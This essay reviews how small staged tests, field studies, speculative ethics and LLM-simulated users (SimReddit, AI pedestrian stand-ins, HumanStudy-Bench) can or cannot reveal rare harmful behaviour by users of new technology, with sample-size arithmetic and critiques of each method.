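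If 1 percent of users would behave in a certain way, a study with 18 participants has a 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17 percent, chance of seeing that behavior at least once. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes 299 participants, the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is at most 0.05. When the share of users who would behave that way, *p*, is small, the number needed is about 3/*p*.

| Share of users who would do it | Chance of a case among 18 people | Chance among 1,000 people | People needed for a 95% chance | Such people among a billion users |
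|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% | Over 99% | 29 | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | Over 99% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 63% | 2,995 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 1% | About 300,000 | 10,000 |

If one person in 100,000 does something, a firm with a few thousand customers could reasonably ignore it, but a firm with a billion users would have 10,000 such people. A small staged test would almost certainly include none of them.

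If none of 18 participants misbehaves, the researcher can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only misbehavior rates above about 15 percent. Even this is optimistic because it treats the participants as a random sample, and colleagues who think alike provide less information than strangers.

It is often easier to find testers who are more likely to spot a weakness (raising *p*) than to find more testers (raising *n*). If half of all skilled testers would find a particular weakness, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of five will find it. This is why the pranksters in Project Vend found so much. However, testers who set out to cheat can't show how often ordinary users would cheat.

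### Being watched

Watching people lowers *p*, since few people would spy on a partner or cheat a shop in front of a researcher with a camera. If observation deters nine out of ten of those who would otherwise misbehave, a 1 percent rate becomes 0.1 percent. The chance of seeing at least one case among 18 people then falls from 17 percent to under 2 percent, and the number of participants needed for a 95 percent chance rises from 299 to about 3,000. Nobody knows the proportion deterred, which must vary a good deal between, say, theft and rudeness.

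Researchers who have tested one device in both a laboratory and the field disagree about how much the setting matters. In 2004 a team at Aalborg University in Denmark tested a handheld patient-record system in a mock hospital ward and in a real one, and concluded that the real ward added very little. Two years later another team at the university tested a mobile system for logging equipment and materials, and found significantly more problems in the field, including some related to mental effort. Both teams were looking for usability problems, which people have no reason to hide. A similar comparison for misuse would require researchers to watch people who believed they were alone, and few ethics boards would approve such a study.

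Even a field study can feel staged. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Japan to cross a road in front of a real driverless car. The researchers coned off an open area and limited the car to 20 km/h. Participants started 3.2 metres from the roadside, where they couldn't see the car, and the car took eight seconds to reach the crossing point. It stopped for them in half the trials and drove on in the other half. In some trials a red or green light strip showed what the car would do, in others a pair of animated eyes did, and in the rest it gave no signal.

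Afterwards, participants rated how much the study resembled real life at 3.1 out of 5, and how genuinely they had behaved at 3.95. They knew that the researchers could stop the car by remote control, and nobody crossed unsafely. The study had no pedestrians who were drunk, late for a train or showing off to friends, and those are the ones a carmaker should worry about. But the outdoor setting did show that bright sunlight made the light strip hard to see, which a laboratory test might have missed.

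### What a larger group would not add

Running a test for longer can partly make up for having few participants. If each user has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying something harmful on any given day, a test with 18 people has under a 2 percent chance of including an attempt if it lasts a day and a 42 percent chance if it lasts a month. This trade-off works only for acts that could happen on any day. Dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks, so one-day sessions would miss it, however many were run.

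Some harm also depends on two particular kinds of people meeting. If one user in 100 would harass a stranger, and another one in 100 would be badly hurt by it, only about one random pair in 5,000 would include one of each. On a public site, though, the harasser can go looking for a victim.

As in Project Vend, participants also lack a criminal's financial motive to repeat a trick that works. Organised attackers make the formula unreliable, because *p* does not stay fixed once one of them finds a weakness and posts instructions. Thousands of people who would never have found it can then use it. For such attacks, whether anyone would think of the trick matters more than how many users would.

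Small staged tests also leave out the market. After a launch, competitors cut prices, other firms build businesses on the product, and its maker may change it to hold people's attention. A test usually covers the product only as its designers first intended it.

A researcher can write some of these missing parts into the script, for example by hiring an actor to play a harasser. But then the researcher has imagined the harm, and participants only react to it. Philosophers of technology have argued for two decades about whether it is worth imagining harms from technology that nobody has built.

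### Nordmann's case against "if and then"

Before defending emergency drills, Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked speculation about future technology. He was writing about nanotechnology and attempts to enhance human beings, but the argument applies to any exercise that begins with an imagined machine. It has five premises:

1. The speculation begins with a conditional: if some technology becomes possible, then people will face some problem.
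2. Often the technology is possible only in the sense that it breaks no law of nature. Nobody knows how to build it.
3. By the end of the sentence the "if" has dropped out, and people treat the problem as one that needs an answer now.
4. Ethical concern is scarce, so whatever a remote problem receives, a present one loses.
5. People can't judge the remote problem properly anyway, because they can't imagine being other than they are.

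Nordmann concludes that people should examine the promises and research programmes that exist today. They can ask whether a promise is credible and whether it would solve an acknowledged problem without needing a picture of the future. He does not object to far-fetched thought experiments as long as nobody mistakes them for foresight.

The third premise is the most persuasive, because he shows how a hypothetical turns into a claim about the present. It is reasonable to think that if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder, but it is a trick to conclude that anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is complicit in murder. He supports the fourth premise well with deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve tremor or severe depression. It was already changing patients' moods at the flick of a switch while ethicists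 were debating machines that read thoughts.

The second premise depends on someone's sense of what is credible, and Nordmann's own examples have held up unevenly. He criticised the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants. Paralysed patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006, and the minutes suggested that at this rate of improvement they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no such trend existed, since a thought may not be an object in the brain that a device could pick up. In 2023 two American teams reported implants with which paralysed people communicated at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implants decoded attempts to speak, not thoughts, so he was right about the mechanism, but the forecast was closer than he expected.

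He also objected when the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating a lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to take it seriously. A rule against considering incredible futures would have excluded human-level AI, yet by 2025 RAND was rehearsing for it with American officials.

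Credibility alone is also the wrong test, because an unlikely harm still deserves attention if it would be bad enough and there is a precaution that takes little money or effort. Scarce attention is a stronger objection to a public debate that occupies a parliament for a year than to a two-hour game.

### What defenders of anticipation reply

The political scientist David Guston is a leading advocate of "anticipatory governance", in which people imagine and criticise emerging technologies together so that they can influence them. Nordmann reports Guston's fear that an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future to focus on the present" may help to perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann answers that people can judge the present against a better world without predicting that such a world will arrive. This answer works for ideals but not for hazards, because someone who wants to prevent a specific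 harm has to think about how it might come about.

Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes NanoFutures, a project in which a team at Arizona State University wrote ten short descriptions of future products in the style of sales literature. To check their credibility, the team asked scientists whether each could work and what stood in the way, and searched 4,700 publications for related research. One product was a tattoo that its wearer could rearrange with magnets. An engineer calculated that the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin, and suggested a removable tattoo instead. Another product used fast DNA sequencing of sewage to screen whole populations, and a senior scientist approved it at once. The sewage product anticipated a real use, as health agencies in many countries began testing sewage for the coronavirus in 2020 and later sequenced it to track variants, though researchers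 had already been testing sewage for poliovirus.

The team published the descriptions on a website, labelled as fiction, and invited visitors to add the social consequences. The scientists removed an idea that could not work as described, which is a good reply to Nordmann's second premise. On the fourth premise, Selin concedes that it often makes more sense to discuss toxicity, fairness and access as present issues. But waiting for the effects to appear raises the Collingridge dilemma, because by then the technology may be hard to change.

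Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. People may use images of the future to predict, to plan a strategy, to explore several possibilities, or to examine the assumptions behind somebody's promises. Nordmann's criticisms apply mainly to attempts to know or control the future, and Urueña thinks they strengthen the case for examining assumptions. Urueña cites similar defenses from van der Burg, who says anticipation helps people reflect before deciding, and Boenink, who says scenarios show how many ways events could go.

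This defence is sound, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim to give early warning. Nordmann's fifth premise is a weak objection to games like METR's, which are set only a year or so ahead.

### A forum full of generated trolls

Simulation can include more people in a test without anyone having to imagine them one at a time. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) presents SimReddit, a tool for people planning a new forum on Reddit. Founders usually try out a forum on a few friends, who are polite to one another. Problems start when strangers join, and several founders told the researchers they had written their rules only after a disaster.

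The founder gives SimReddit the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten example members, such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 expands the ten into 1,000 members with related interests. For each post, the program gives GPT-3 a member's description, the purpose and the rules, and prompts it for a headline. It then adds replies, with a weighted random choice after each one to determine whether the conversation continues. About half the time, the reply comes from a member new to the conversation. The founder can also insert a troll into any conversation, try out a moderator's response and see several versions of what happens next. The rules influence the generated members' behavior, but some members still break them.

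In the first of two evaluations, the researchers rebuilt 50 real forums that had opened after the model's release and showed people pairs of conversations, one real and one generated. People misjudged which was real 41 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When paid participants had written the fakes, the error rate was 32 percent.

In the second, 16 people with experience of designing or moderating online communities used the tool to plan a forum, and 15 changed their plans after reading the first results. One, who hoped for serious discussion of international affairs, got a post about Russian troops entering Ukraine and started thinking about organised propaganda. A man planning a forum for urban explorers saw that teasing nervous members could easily turn misogynistic. Another decided to ban calling players "noobs".

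Fifteen of the 16 founders were not surprised that trolls turned up. Park and colleagues think that the tool works by reminding founders of things they have seen before, and that examples do this better than a checklist. That is useful, but neither evaluation shows that the tool predicts anything. People failed to spot the fakes, so single conversations looked real, but the forum may still have contained the wrong mixture of them. The study ended before any of the planned forums opened, so nobody could compare the new rules with what members did.

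### Stand-ins for a field study and for classic experiments

Simulated participants can err in the other direction, by behaving too much alike. Gui and colleagues also built an AI stand-in for each of their 20 pedestrians, using a model that interprets video. Two weeks before the field study, each person had filled in a questionnaire about their background, personality and views on driverless cars. Using the answers directly failed at first because some stand-ins gave too much weight to a personality score and never crossed, whatever the car did. In the final version, the model turned each person's answers into a short description. The stand-in then watched one-second clips of the approaching car, filmed from five points on the path, and chose after each clip whether to move.

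| Measure | 20 people | 20 AI stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before stepping into the road | 5.07 seconds | 5.25 seconds |
| Standard deviation of that time | 1.67 seconds | 0.72 seconds |
| Trust in the car (1 to 5) | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| Confidence in their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 4.53 |
| How genuine their own behaviour was (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 5.00 |

The simulated users and the people had similar average crossing times and trust, but the variance in crossing times was more than five times as large among the people. None of the simulated users showed either of two confusions about the car's signals that could get someone hurt. Two people thought the car's eyes showed where it was about to drive, not that it had noticed them, and three weren't sure whether the green light was for them or for the car. If the simulated users had varied as the people did, the chance that none of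 the 20 would show the first confusion would have been about one in eight, and the chance that none would show the second about one in 26.

Gui and colleagues conclude that simulated users are reliable for larger groups, because some comparisons with five people showed significant differences in crossing time and the comparison with all 20 did not. But two groups can differ even when a test finds no significant difference. A planner looking for danger also needs to see extreme cases, and the researchers advise against using simulated users to find overlooked problems. Of five senior researchers they interviewed, two would use simulated users to support a field study, two would not, and one was undecided.

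Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested AI participants more broadly in *HumanStudy-Bench*. They rebuilt 12 classic experiments in psychology and economics, published between 1946 and 2007, and ran them with ten language models. They tried each model with no role, with an instruction to act as a participant, with a participant's age, sex and occupation, and with those details plus an invented life story. They analysed the simulated answers with the same statistical tests used on the original human data.

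One score measures agreement about whether an effect exists. If π_h is the probability, judged from the human data, that the effect is real, and π_a the same probability judged from the simulated data, the score in its basic form is:

π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

The researchers chose experiments with well-established effects, so π_h is nearly 1 and the score is roughly π_a. Simulated data that gave no evidence for or against an effect would score 0.5 on this formula. Single models averaged 0.40, and the best combination of model and role reached 0.53. The full version of the formula also penalizes effects in the wrong direction.

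A second score compares the sizes of the simulated and real effects, with 1 being a perfect match. Because of chance variation, even an ideal repeat of the experiments with people would score only about 0.93, but the best simulation scored 0.27. The models usually either reproduced an effect or missed it almost entirely. They were also poor at distinguishing large effects from small ones, which someone choosing between two designs would want to do.

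Demographic details helped nine of the ten models, but adding life stories brought no consistent further gain. Mixing answers from all ten models made the results worse. Liu and colleagues also found no advantage for larger models, but most of the ten were smaller, cheaper versions, so a flagship model might do better.

### Old behaviour in new places

The models in that study mostly recognised the famous experiments but still failed to reproduce their results. A model can evidently remember a result without being able to produce hundreds of answers that vary as people's do. Simulated users can therefore repeat what is in their training data, but in the wrong proportions.

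Simulated users can also combine old behaviour into something that looks new. The version of GPT-3 behind SimReddit had no COVID-19 material in its training data. When the researchers asked for a forum about COVID vaccines, one generated member asked whether to get the vaccine, and another replied with arguments against flu vaccines and advised skipping them all. Similar exchanges later took place on real forums. For a forum about long COVID, a name that gave the model fewer clues, it produced an irrelevant post about heart valves. The model dates from 2020, so its post about Russian troops was probably echoing the fighting that began in 2014 rather than predicting later events.

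Simulation therefore adds rare behaviour when someone thinks to ask for it. A founder who requests a troll gets one every time, which amounts to setting *p* to 1. Simulation is much worse at producing rare behaviour that nobody requested. The 1,000 generated members all descend from ten examples, so they don't count as 1,000 independent people in the sampling formula. Park and colleagues expect their method to show more variety than a small group of test users. That may be true of abusive comments, which are common online, but Gui's pedestrians, facing an unfamiliar machine, varied more than their stand-ins did.

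Simulated users can also act only through the channels the software provides. SimReddit generates posts and replies but not votes or private messages, so it can't show members rigging votes with fake accounts or harassing someone privately. Park and colleagues warn that abuse often drives women and minorities out of online discussions, and that a model trained on those discussions may leave them out too. They also worry that a founder who has read a long list of generated problems will feel sure there are no others.

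Researchers could measure how often this confidence is misplaced by using forums that opened after a model's training data ended. They could simulate each one from its founder's original description, list the kinds of misbehaviour that appear, and compare that list with the rules moderators later had to add, counting hits, misses and false alarms. Park and colleagues already had 50 suitable forums, but used them to test whether the conversations looked real.
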